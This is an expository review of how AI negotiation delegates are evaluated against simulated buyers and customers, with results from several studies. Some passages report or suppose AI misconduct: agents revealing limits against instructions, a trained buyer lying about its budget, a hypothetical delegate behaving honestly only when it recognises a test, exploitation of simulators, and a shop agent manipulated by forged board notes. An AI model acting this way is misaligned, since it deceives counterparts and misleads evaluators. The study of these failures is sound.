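Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, used the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. The human negotiations came from an earlier experiment. For the comparison, each of four small OpenAI models bargained with itself 100 times. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, y = d + b·tanh(ax − c), to each side's offers y over the rounds x. The steep part of this curve, where most of the conceding happens, is about 1.32/|a| rounds wide. Their *rigidity* index is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T) for a negotiation of T rounds, so a value near 1 means one short burst of concessions and a value near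 0 means steady ones. *Burstiness* measures how fast the concessions come at their peak, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for sellers who could write messages as well as prices:

| Seller | Burstiness | Rigidity | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.51 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.49 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | 0.50 | 0.56 | $226,300 |
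| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.58 | $225,000 |

By these measures, GPT-4o-mini paced its concessions almost exactly as human sellers did. But its median deal was at the seller's limit, a surplus share of 0, while people split the surplus evenly. A buying delegate tested against this seller would typically capture the whole surplus, and the tester might conclude that the delegate was excellent.

The models' buyers looked less human. Their rigidity ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, compared with 0.64 for people, so they conceded steadily where people held firm and then moved. Self-play prices alone can't show that the sellers were weak, but three of the four models often revealed their limit early when selling, although their instructions forbade it.

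Shah and colleagues also changed each side's alternatives and time pressure. A seller with a good alternative and plenty of time should get a better price than one with neither. But with o4-mini and a full description of the house, the weak seller got a higher median price ($235,000) than the strong one ($226,300). A buyer like this could mislead an evaluator about any delegate whose skill is using a strong position. All four models are small and from one company, so the paper's claim that better models do not bargain better needs testing on larger ones.

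Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, found that people and language models reached similar outcomes but bargained differently. In their experiment, 216 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Every player valued green chips at $0.50 each and had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for each other color. Players took turns proposing a total of nine trades and kept their gains as a bonus. The researchers gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of *Bayesian agents*, programs that estimate the other players' values from which trades those players accept and refuse, then propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

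In the version with three colors, people achieved 59 per cent of the greatest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent, but they bargained differently. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and others turned down many of their proposals. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it requested, sometimes at a loss to itself, and the other GPT-4o players usually accepted. An evaluator who compared only the gains would miss this difference and call GPT-4o a good stand-in for a person. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but they still did best, with 74 to 80 per cent across the three versions of the game.

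Each group contained only one kind of player, so the study doesn't show how much a greedy delegate would win from people or from GPT-4o. The moves suggest that a greedy delegate would do better against GPT-4o, in which case a simulation would overstate how well it does against people. Both language models in the main comparison date from 2024, and newer ones may concede less. The researchers tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose a valid trade.

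There is little data on how often people and current models reach an impasse, meaning they fail to close a feasible deal, in the same task. People refuse 16 per cent of ultimatum offers, while models miss 1 or 2 per cent of deals in some price-bargaining tests. This gap suggests that simulated buyers agree too often, but the tasks are too different to show by how much.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

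A much larger comparison of people and simulators comes from customer service, which is not bargaining. The customer wants a refund or a new flight, the company's agent is meant to provide whatever the rules allow, and there is no bargaining zone to divide. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, took 165 airline and retail tasks from an existing benchmark in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people, in three separate groups, play the customer instead and compared them with 31 simulators. The same GPT-5.2 agent served all of them.

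They summarized the resemblance in an index from 0 to 100 that averages six scores: communication style, how much information the customer shares, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the customer's ratings of the service, and how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its rate with people. The human groups scored 92.7 rather than 100 when compared with one another, because people also differ. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

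The simulators were too polite, too forthcoming and too patient. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49 per cent were polite, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number in the first message, while a real customer might say only that they wanted to return something. When the agent went wrong, simulators were less likely than people to blame it and more likely to suggest another approach. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators, and most of the general-purpose models made its job easier than people did.

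The separate scores are more useful than the average, because a simulator can do well on style and badly on outcomes. To compare outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels and measured the gap at each level between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. GPT-4o had the smallest average gap of the proprietary models they highlight, at 9.6 percentage points, but its style score was only 31.5. GPT-5.1 had a style score of 47.3 and the most humanlike reactions to errors, but a gap of 17.2 points. The human groups differed from one another by 8.1 points.

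Making a simulator behave more like people is difficult. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings about real customers. Some of its habits became more like people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behavior scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models.

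Zhou and colleagues compared simulators using one service agent, then repeated the comparison with another and got largely the same ranking of simulators. This doesn't show whether simulators rank service agents as people do. The researchers recommend testing that by giving people a smaller set of the same tasks. An easy simulated customer wouldn't change the ranking of agents if it helped them all equally, but it probably helps most the agents that are worst at getting information out of a vague or annoyed person, since it never requires them to.

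Volunteering information weakens a negotiator's position. If a buyer says in her first message that she needs the camera for a wedding on Saturday and can spend $100, she gives away most of her bargaining power, and a delegate that asks good questions has no advantage over one that asks none.

### Programs that people wrote to stand in for themselves

Before language models, researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel replaced human counterparts with negotiating programs written by students, hoping that each program would bargain like the student who wrote it. Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators Using Peer Designed Agents*, tested 50 of these *peer-designed agents* alongside more than 300 people. The study is unusual because it checked whether negotiators ranked the same against the substitutes as against people.

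In one scenario, an employer and a job candidate negotiated a contract, and in another, England and Zimbabwe negotiated a tobacco treaty. The researchers had built two automated negotiators, KBAgent and QOAgent, to bargain with people. Each agent played all four roles, against the students' programs and against people. The table gives KBAgent's average score minus QOAgent's.

| Role | Against students' programs | Against people |
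|---|---|---|
| Employer | −28.4 | 55.4 |
| Job candidate | 19.0 | 84.9 |
| England | 56.6 | 235.6 |
| Zimbabwe | 22.0 | 146.5 |

KBAgent did better than the other negotiator against people in all four roles, and the students' programs predicted this in three. Random guesses would be right at least three times out of four with probability 5/16, so this is weak evidence. In the three roles the programs predicted correctly, KBAgent's lead was four to seven times as large against people as against the programs. An evaluator who relied on the programs might have thought the two negotiators were nearly equal.

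Lin and colleagues also asked whether a negotiator that outscores the programs in a given role will outscore people in that role too. The results with programs and people agreed in 10 of 11 comparisons, including those for a third negotiator that played a game of trading colored chips. But the negotiators outscored people in 9 of the 11, so always predicting that result would have been right almost as often. The researchers claim only that the programs can show which side does better, not by how much, and they recommend using the programs as a first check before testing with people.

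Later work from the same university found limits. *Evaluating the applicability of peer-designed agents in mechanisms evaluation* (Elmalech and Sarne, 2012) compared 31 programs with 150 people in an online shopping task and found that the resemblance varied with the setting and the measure. *Peer-Design Agents for Reliably Evaluating Distribution of Outcomes in Environments Involving People* (Mash, Lin and Sarne, 2014) compared whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages, using 132 programs and 708 people in eight variants of three games. The games, none of which involves haggling, were a joint search for the lowest price, blackjack, and a game in which two players decide when to stop and take a growing pot.

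In six variants, a statistical test found no significant difference between the programs and the general public. It found one in the other two, which were the variants in which the computer science students who wrote the programs also played differently from the public. A lack of significant difference doesn't prove that the distributions are the same, but the pattern fits the explanation that the programs played like the students who wrote them, who played like the public in only some variants.

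The same experiment is relevant to describing a buyer to a language model in writing. Mash and colleagues asked members of the public to explain their strategies in words, and a programmer turned the explanations into agents. Only 19 to 46 per cent of the explanations, depending on the game, were precise enough to program. One type of blackjack player, for example, would stop when the total was "close" to 21. Although the strategies came from the public, the resulting agents differed significantly from the public in five of the eight variants. A language model given such a description would apply its own threshold for "close". The description may also be inaccurate, since a buyer who calls herself a tough negotiator may not be one.

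*Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021), which came after the work on peer-designed agents, offers some evidence on whether simulation ranks agents correctly. In its experiment, 101 people each negotiated with several trained agents in random order. The paper's favored agent gained more of an advantage than one alternative and reached more efficient deals than another, as it had in simulation. Participants' opinions of which agent negotiated well did not always match the results. These agents predate today's language models, and the experiment does not show whether a language model playing a buyer would also rank agents correctly.

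### What polite buyers leave out

*The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, July 2026) retells an episode that The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025. Anthropic had set up a small shop in the Journal's newsroom, run by an AI agent called Claudius. Nearly 70 journalists dealt with the agent over Slack, and twice they talked it into cutting every price to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the authority of its supervisor, another AI agent. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and finished more than $1,000 in debt.

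Claudius had already spent months running a shop in Anthropic's own offices. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models, better tools and stricter procedures had made it much better at dealing with customers acting in good faith, but staff who set out to trick it still succeeded. One of them claimed, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the supervisor, and the agent then announced that a member of staff had become chief executive. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them bargain like a friend who wants to be nice. It says it ran a real shop partly because simulation has limits and real customers create a variety of situations.

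A simulated customer that apologizes when the agent makes a mistake will not forge board minutes, and an evaluator might not think to write a customer who argues about the agent's political heritage. People also keep trying after a failure and can copy what worked for a colleague, whereas each replay episode starts from a clean state.

The damage also spread beyond the conversation where it began. If one customer in 70 can persuade an agent to sell at zero, the agent loses the price of one item in 70 when it handles each sale separately, as replay assumes. If that customer can persuade it to set every price to zero, the other 69 customers also get their goods free. An average over independent episodes would not include this loss, so evaluating a delegate that shares memory or prices across customers requires running many customers through the same shop.

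The journalists were there to test the agent, and most shoppers are less determined, so hostile customers belong in a simulation as a separate type, like the fraudulent buyers discussed earlier. *Comparing Agents' Success Against People in Security Domains* (2011) similarly used peer-designed agents, which are programs written by people, to test agents meant for encounters with hostile and manipulative people.

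### If the other side is also an AI agent

Resemblance to people may be the wrong standard if real counterparts are increasingly AI agents. In that case, the camera seller's delegate should face simulated buyers that behave like the agents buyers actually send, even if their bargaining looks strange to a person. In an example from *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), a buyer running on GPT-4o-mini offered $350, and the seller, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused and asked for $375. A person would normally raise the offer, but the buyer lowered it, and the two still reached a deal. The researchers say that such moves would stall with a human counterpart, and they ask whether developers should steer models towards human habits or build on the models' own strengths.

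If a delegate will meet only other agents, its simulated counterparts don't need to behave like people. This makes evaluation easier, because the evaluator can often run the same model that the buyer's agent uses. A solver may then be a more accurate stand-in than a sampler. The comparison of moves, endings and rankings still applies, but with deployed agents instead of people, because the same model may bargain differently under a shopping company's full instructions.

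People still choose those agents' limits and write their instructions. Qian and colleagues point out that outcomes in the car experiment varied even more between AI agents than between people. So even when agents negotiate on both sides, the evaluator still needs to know about people, but needs to know how a buyer instructs her agent rather than how she haggles.

Many negotiations will pair an AI delegate with a human buyer, but the available human data, from the house sale and the chip game, records people bargaining with other people. Qian and colleagues suggest that people offered fair trades partly because they expected their partners to care about fairness, and that they may bargain harder once they realize they face a model that concedes easily. A simulator that copied human-to-human bargaining perfectly could therefore still be too gentle. To find out, an evaluator would have to record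 people who know that the seller is an AI agent, and record them again as they learn what such agents will accept.

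## When does a policy win only against the simulator?

A simulated buyer that gives in too easily does the most harm when someone uses it to improve a delegate. The delegate then learns whatever raises its price in simulation, including habits that would fail with people. Scoring well through such habits is called *simulator exploitation*.

A policy wins only against the simulator when it relies on a pattern that real counterparts don't share. This is easy to mistake for skill at reading a counterpart, because the transcripts can be identical. Suppose a simulated buyer mentions a wedding on Saturday, and the delegate holds out for $90 and gets it. If real buyers in a hurry also pay more, the delegate bargained well. If the simulated buyer gave in only because its program raises the offer after every second refusal, the delegate exploited the simulator. A delegate that refuses once, watches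 the reaction and then decides whether to hold firm can do the same with a person. One that always refuses twice because that worked in development will lose the people who leave after the first refusal.

A good score is also poor evidence that a delegate understands its counterpart. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave language-model agents information about what their negotiating partner valued. The agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but the informed side did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome. Since agents can understand a counterpart without gaining from it, a delegate could also score well in simulation without that understanding.

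### How a delegate comes to depend on the simulator

The simplest case is a simulator with a fixed acceptance threshold. Suppose every simulated buyer has a limit of $100 and accepts any price up to $90. A delegate that always asks for $90 gets a surplus share of 0.75 every time, and one that always asks for $80 gets 0.50. Suppose that among real buyers with the same limit, a third would accept at most $90, a third at most $80 and a third at most $70. The first delegate sells to one buyer in three and averages a share of 0.25, while the second sells to two in three and averages 0.33.

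Test situations can have exploitable patterns too. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) cites MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor tries to model its opponent. MiCRO beat the strongest entrants from four editions of the ANAC contest by exploiting patterns in the contest's classic negotiation problems.

A simulator that nearly always concedes rewards stubbornness. If a simulated buyer starts at $60 and adds $5 after each refusal, a delegate can repeat its opening demand eight times and collect the full $100. Simulators that are too cooperative, like the customers that Zhou and colleagues studied, make this repetition look like skill. A language model playing the buyer can also exceed its own limit and agree to $110. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used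 software to intercept any reply in which a simulated seller broke its cost limit, so that the buyer they were training could not profit from "hallucinated" concessions. This rules out impossible prices, but a seller can still concede too quickly within its limit.

Two agents built on the same model may also share conventions. Suppose the model strongly tends to settle halfway between the last two prices. The buyer has offered $60, so the delegate asks for $130, proposes to meet in the middle and gets $95. A person, or a buyer running on another model, might not take $130 seriously. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, use an extreme version of this in a proof. They imagine a counterpart that accepts a worthwhile offer only if it comes with one particular message, and otherwise ends the talks. A delegate that knows the message can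 take the whole surplus, while one that doesn't gets almost nothing. They can choose whichever message a given delegate is least likely to send, so no single policy is best against every counterpart. Any gain from messages that the other agent mistakes for instructions also disappears when the buyer is a person.

The same researchers built an agent that keeps a private simulation of its counterpart. Before each move, the agent drafts several candidate messages, five in most experiments. A second language model reads the record of earlier negotiations with this counterpart and plays the counterpart while the agent simulates the rest of the negotiation for each candidate. The agent then sends the message with the best simulated result. Learning about an opponent from past negotiations is a real skill, and the private simulation became more accurate as the record grew.

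A delegate's private simulation of its counterpart becomes a problem for an evaluator if the same model also plays the test counterpart. The researchers prove that the simulation's errors add up turn by turn. If the probabilities it gives to possible replies differ from the true ones by at most ε at each turn, measured as the largest gap for any set of replies, then its forecast of the final reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is wrong by no more than the sum of ε over the counterpart's remaining turns. With five replies to come and an ε of 0.05, the forecast could be off by as much as 0.25, or $10 in the camera sale. If the evaluator's buyer runs on the same model with similar instructions, ε is close to 0 and the delegate can accurately predict every buyer's reactions, which it won't be able to do with people.

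Liu, Wang and colleagues were aware of this danger. Their agent's private simulation normally ran on the agent's own model, but when both negotiators used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they switched the simulation to the smaller Flash-Lite "to avoid self-modeling bias". Flash-Lite is closely related to Flash, so their tests on other opponents are more informative. A Gemini agent using the method did better than plain Gemini against opponents running on Claude, Qwen and Llama, as buyer and as seller, though each result averages only ten runs. The method therefore doesn't need a matching model, but it does need repeated meetings with the same opponent, and the woman with the camera meets each buyer once. With no record to learn from, her delegate's private simulation would rely on the model's own habits, and a test buyer running on the same model would overstate the delegate's performance most.

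The last route is test recognition, in which a delegate might identify simulated buyers by their tidy, forthcoming messages and bargain honestly with them, but invent rival bidders when a real person writes "still available?" An evaluator can look for this by keeping each simulated buyer's limit and decision rule and changing only the style of its messages, for instance by making them short and misspelled. If the delegate's offers or honesty change, the evaluator should find out why. A change in offers alone isn't proof of test recognition, because a good negotiator might reasonably treat a curt buyer differently, but that wouldn't justify a change in honesty.

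### Picking the best prompt is enough

None of these routes requires training. Someone who writes fifty prompts and keeps the one with the highest simulated score will tend to choose a prompt that suits the simulator.

Think of each prompt's simulated score as the sum of its real quality, an advantage that exists only with this simulator, and sampling error. Suppose the three parts are independent and roughly normal across prompts, with standard deviations of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.015. The total then has a standard deviation of about 0.052. The best of fifty draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the winning prompt should score about 0.117 more than a typical one. Each part contributes in proportion to its variance:

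| Source of the winner's lead | Size |
|---|---|
| Real quality | 0.039 |
| Advantage with this simulator only | 0.069 |
| Sampling error | 0.010 |

The winner is better than a typical prompt, but by only a third as much as the scores suggest. Rerunning it on fresh episodes with the same simulator removes only the 0.010. Writing more prompts widens the gap between the simulated lead and the real one. With ten prompts, the expected lead is 0.080, of which 0.027 is real, so going from ten to fifty adds 0.037 to the simulated score but only 0.012 to what the principal would get from real buyers.

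Training against a frozen counterpart makes a policy more likely to win only against the simulator. Choosing the best of fifty prompts can select an exploit only if one of the prompts already contains it. Reinforcement learning generates thousands of conversations and makes the moves that earn more reward more frequent. If one conversation in a thousand happens to contain a phrase that makes the simulated buyer give up, training can teach the policy to use that phrase regularly. The simulated buyer never learns, although a person who had lost twice to the same trick would probably stop falling for it. Training doesn't always find such tricks. The small models that Bergemann and colleagues trained against GPT-4.1 hardly improved even against that model.

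### The negotiators of 2017

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Deal or No Deal?* with some of the first neural networks to negotiate in unrestricted English. Their team at Facebook collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got 0 if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a network to imitate these dialogues, then froze one copy as the simulated partner and used reinforcement learning to improve another copy over 4,086 conversations.

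They also tried a planning method called rollouts, in which the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best average result. The imitator had learned to predict both speakers' words, so the agent without reinforcement learning planned with the same network that played its partner in the test.

The researchers tested every version against the frozen imitator and against people, who believed they were dealing with other people. Scores are out of 10 and count failed negotiations as 0.

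| Agent | Score with the simulator | Score with people | Deals with the simulator | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | **5.2** | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| Both | **8.3** | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

The agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts led the imitator by 2.9 points in simulation but did no better than it with people. Lewis and colleagues presented the results more favorably. That agent did outscore its human partners, by 4.6 to 4.2, and averaged 8.0 in the deals it closed, but a principal choosing between delegates also has to count the 43 per cent of negotiations that failed. The table of results has no confidence intervals, so reinforcement learning may not really have hurt the agent's score with people, but it clearly didn't bring the gain seen in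 simulation. The agent that used rollouts alone kept about a quarter of its simulated advantage with people.

People often preferred 0 points to giving in to an uncompromising partner, but the imitator did not reproduce this. The improved agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitator than on people. They also began opening messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. The researchers suggest that people had usually written such openings at the end of a negotiation, when their partners rarely bargained any further, so the network learned to use them to get offers accepted.

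The researchers froze the partner because the pair drifted away from human language when both networks were updated. Even with a frozen partner, the agent's English drifted a little, although they followed every four reinforcement updates with one round of imitation training to prevent this. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real human messages, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. The change was larger with rollouts. When the researchers ranked 2,083 human messages by how well they suited the agent at a given point, the message a person had sent there ranked about 522nd on average for the imitator and 860th for the agent that used both reinforcement learning and rollouts. They note that some of this may reflect different strategic choices rather than worse English. Still, a developer has to choose between a partner that keeps sounding human but never adapts and one that adapts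 but may develop a private code with the delegate.

### Agents trained with today's simulated users

Nearly a decade later, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with people, this time for general assistants, in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same small model, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user, the usual method. Another was the same language model after further training on messages real people sent to chatbots. Language-model judges scored each conversation from 0 to 100.

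The assistant trained with the role-player improved from 68.5 to 88.5 in conversations with that role-player. The researchers then had 283 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two anonymous assistants side by side. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one 50.6 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained one. On a benchmark of real users' requests, using a larger model as the role-player didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger simulator trained on real messages did. This suggests that the role-player's weakness was not a lack of fluency.

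Negotiators have done better than that against an unfamiliar opponent, though they weren't tested on people. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a buyer on a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, against a seller running on the same model. The reward was the buyer's share of the surplus, and it went negative for overspending. On 128 products not used in training, the trained buyer averaged 0.766 against that seller, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.402. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer's average fell to 0.408 and the GPT-5.4 buyer's to 0.182. The trained buyer's deal rate also fell from 92 to 75 per cent, while the GPT-5.4 buyer's stayed at about 91 per cent.

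The researchers conclude that their buyer learned transferable strategies instead of exploiting patterns in its training partner. Its lead over GPT-5.4 against the new seller supports the claim that its strategies transfer, but the fall in deals suggests that some of its success depended on the training partner. In one transcript, the buyer has a budget of $56 for a $70 beauty product, opens at $10 and settles at $30 after falsely saying it can go no higher. A human seller might have ended the conversation after the $10 offer.

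A training simulation can also leave out part of the market. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues, some of whom work for a freight company, simulated shippers and carriers that bargain over many routes at once before a matching procedure pairs them. A carrier agent trained only in isolated negotiations got a match 62 per cent of the time. When they made shippers scarce, so that carriers had to compete for them, the figure fell to 16 per cent. The agent could offer a good price and still lose the job to a cheaper carrier. The camera seller's delegate would have the same trouble if its simulated buyers never looked at another listing.

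When a policy appears to have overfitted its simulator in a single training run, the cause may just be noise between runs. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained two customer-service agents with simulated users built on different models. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points, but after eight passes the order had reversed. In their main experiments, three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points.

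### Testing with unfamiliar counterparts

Evaluators can look for simulator exploitation by testing the delegate on *held-out counterparts*, which its developers never used for training or for choosing between versions. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a DeepMind benchmark that takes this approach in small computer games about sharing resources, coordinating and competing. Developers may train their agents in a game without limit, but not with the other players who will appear in the test. The first release had more than 80 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the same protocol.

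Several agents in Leibo and colleagues' experiments did well with the partners they had trained with but badly with unfamiliar ones. Agents rewarded for the group's total score had learned only to cooperate, because their training partners cooperated too, and uncooperative new partners took advantage of them. The benchmark is a precedent for the method, but it left out games that depend on language, so it is not direct evidence about negotiation.

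The evaluator needs to hold out whole families of counterparts, where a family shares a model, a prompt template or a decision rule. If twenty buyers come from one template, moving five of them to the test set achieves very little. Lewis and colleagues tested on new sets of items, and Liu, Chen and colleagues on new products, but in each case the main test partner was the one from training. The 2017 agent's score of 7.1 comes from such a test. Testing on new situations shows that the delegate hasn't memorised the old ones, but it can't reveal whether the delegate relies on the partner's habits.

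Replacing the model behind the simulated buyer tests whether the policy wins because of conventions it shares with that model or a private simulation that happens to match it. The new model should come from a different developer, since two versions from one company may have the same habits. Everything else, including the limits and instructions, should stay the same so that a change in the score has only one likely cause.

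The evaluator can detect a memorised threshold by moving it slightly. If the simulated buyers now accept only $85 or less, the delegate that always asks for $90 falls from a share of 0.75 to 0. A delegate that starts at $98 and comes down gradually until the buyer accepts will still get about 0.6. The same check works for the buyer's patience and the size of its concessions. A small change in the buyer should cause a small change in the score, and a collapse shows that the delegate had memorised a specific value.

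A more demanding test is to freeze the delegate and train a buyer to beat it. The trained buyer might discover that the delegate drops its price by $5 whenever someone asks for time to think. Real buyers could find this out too, especially if their own agents have practised against a popular delegate. The trained buyer should be rewarded for its own savings, not for the delegate's losses, because Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that some opponent can reduce any policy's payoff to almost nothing by insisting on a message the policy rarely sends. A buyer rewarded for its own savings has no reason to do this, since it saves nothing by rejecting good offers.

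If the trained buyer finds no weakness, that is only mildly reassuring, because its training may have missed one. Leibo and colleagues trained agents directly on individual test scenarios to estimate the highest achievable score, but in some games these agents did worse than agents that had never encountered the test players.

Each held-out family can also be used for only a limited number of tests. If the developers see the held-out score, revise the prompt and test again, they are selecting on the held-out counterparts, so the calculation for the fifty prompts also applies to them.

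### Measuring the advantage that did not transfer

A policy nearly always scores differently on unfamiliar counterparts, partly because some are harder to bargain with than others. The evaluator therefore needs a reference policy, run against both sets. With π for the policy and "ref" for the reference, the advantage that failed to transfer is

T = [ V_tuning(π) − V_tuning(ref) ] − [ V_held-out(π) − V_held-out(ref) ]

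Suppose the policy wins an average share of 0.62 against the simulators used for tuning and 0.47 against held-out ones, while the reference wins 0.50 and 0.49, respectively.

| | Tuning simulators | Held-out simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Policy's advantage | 0.12 | −0.02 |

T is 0.12 − (−0.02) = 0.14, so the policy has lost its whole advantage of 0.12 and now trails the reference by 0.02. The policy's own fall of 0.15 doesn't show this alone, because the reference could have fallen by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.35. In that case the held-out buyers would have been tougher, the policy would still lead by 0.12, and T would be 0. Similarly, Suh and colleagues compare assistants only within one simulator, because cooperative simulators produce higher scores for every assistant.

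With 400 episodes behind each of the four averages, a standard deviation of 0.30 and no pairing, T has a standard error of 0.03, so its value of 0.14 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The deficit of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.021 and is compatible with no difference. Standard errors based on the number of episodes also understate the uncertainty if the evaluator held out only a few families. If the policy's advantage in three families is −0.10, 0.00 and +0.04, the average is −0.02, but its standard error across families is about 0.04. Running more episodes with the same three families won't reduce that standard error much.

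The published results allow the same calculation. The table below puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but they measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Policy and reference | Advantage with training counterpart | Advantage with new counterpart | Did not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues: reinforcement learning against imitation | 0.17 | −0.04 (people) | 0.21 |
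| Lewis and colleagues: both methods against imitation | 0.29 | −0.01 (people) | 0.30 |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues: trained buyer against GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.23 (GPT-5.4 as seller) | 0.14 |
| Suh and colleagues: trained with role-player against untrained | 0.20 | 0.12 (new simulator) | 0.08 |
| Suh and colleagues: trained with simulator based on real messages against untrained | 0.22 | 0.22 (new simulator) | 0.00 |

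Like the policy in the worked example, the trained buyer lost about 0.14, but it started with a much larger lead and is still well ahead. T indicates how far to distrust the tuning score, but the choice between the two policies should depend on the advantage that remains.

T also depends on the reference. If the untrained version of the buyer's own model replaces GPT-5.4, its scores of 0.013 and −0.274 make the advantage 0.75 with the training seller and 0.68 with the new one, and T falls to 0.07. A good reference is a plain delegate that nobody has tuned on either set. A delegate tuned on the same simulators as the policy would also lose its false advantage, which would hide the policy's loss. A delegate that always proposes an even split is a poor choice too, because it may get close to 0.50 from both easy and difficult buyers and so can't show which set is harder. Using two or three references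 shows how much T depends on the choice.

### When all the simulators share a flaw

A held-out test detects only the faults that differ between simulators. Suppose a delegate uses curt ultimatums, and buyers built on models from four companies all put up with them. The delegate scores 0.62 against both the tuning buyers and the held-out ones, the polite reference scores 0.50 against both, and T is 0. If three in ten real buyers leave when they get an ultimatum and the rest behave as the simulators did, the delegate's average with real buyers is 0.7 × 0.62 ≈ 0.43, while the reference still scores 0.50. Such shared flaws are plausible because companies train their models in similar ways to be helpful and agreeable.

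Suh and colleagues' experiment seems to include a policy that won only against simulators. The assistant trained with the role-player beat the untrained one with all five simulators in their comparison, including two based on real people's messages. Its lead was 20 points with its own simulator and about 12 with those two, so a held-out test would have shown a smaller but still substantial improvement. People, however, had no preference between the two assistants. The simulators may all have lacked something that matters to people, or the fault may lie with the language-model judges, whose scores were the reward in both training and the cross-simulator test. The human study covered only writing tasks, which could also explain some of the difference. Changing the simulated user but keeping the same judge would not remove any flaw in the judge. Negotiation has an advantage here because the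 price can be measured without one.

*MIMESIS* (2026), which presents a user simulator trained on human conversations, proposes grading simulators on how well agents trained with them perform elsewhere, as well as on their resemblance to people. Agents trained with its simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine simulated users that neither group had met in training, and did so with all nine. This broad held-out test is good evidence that the agents did not depend on one simulator. However, all nine users were still models, so if they all tolerated something that a person would not, all nine results would be wrong in the same direction.

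## How can a few real negotiations correct a simulated score?

A mistake that every simulator makes will show up only in negotiations with people. These are slow and expensive, so an evaluator may be able to afford 60 of them alongside several thousand simulated ones. Sixty is too few to score a delegate precisely, but it is enough to estimate how far the simulated score is off:

1. Simulate 2,000 episodes drawn from the population that the score should cover, and average the results.
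2. Draw 60 more situations at random from the same population and have the delegate bargain in them with real people.
3. Simulate a *twin* of each real negotiation, with the same item, limits, opening party and delegate.
4. Subtract each twin's score from the real score and average the 60 differences.
5. Add this average to the simulated score.

Suppose the evaluator pays people to play the buyer, gives each a private limit and lets them keep part of what they save. The simulated episodes average a surplus share of 0.58. The 60 differences average −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the corrected score is 0.49. Its standard error combines the sampling error of the differences with that of the simulations:

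√( 0.25²/60 + 0.30²/2,000 ) ≈ 0.033

The 95 per cent interval is therefore about 0.49 ± 0.065. The 60 real negotiations alone, with a standard deviation of 0.30, would give an interval of ± 0.076. Without simulation, the evaluator would need about 83 real negotiations to match the corrected score's precision. Running 20,000 simulated episodes instead of 2,000 would narrow the interval only to ± 0.063, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences.

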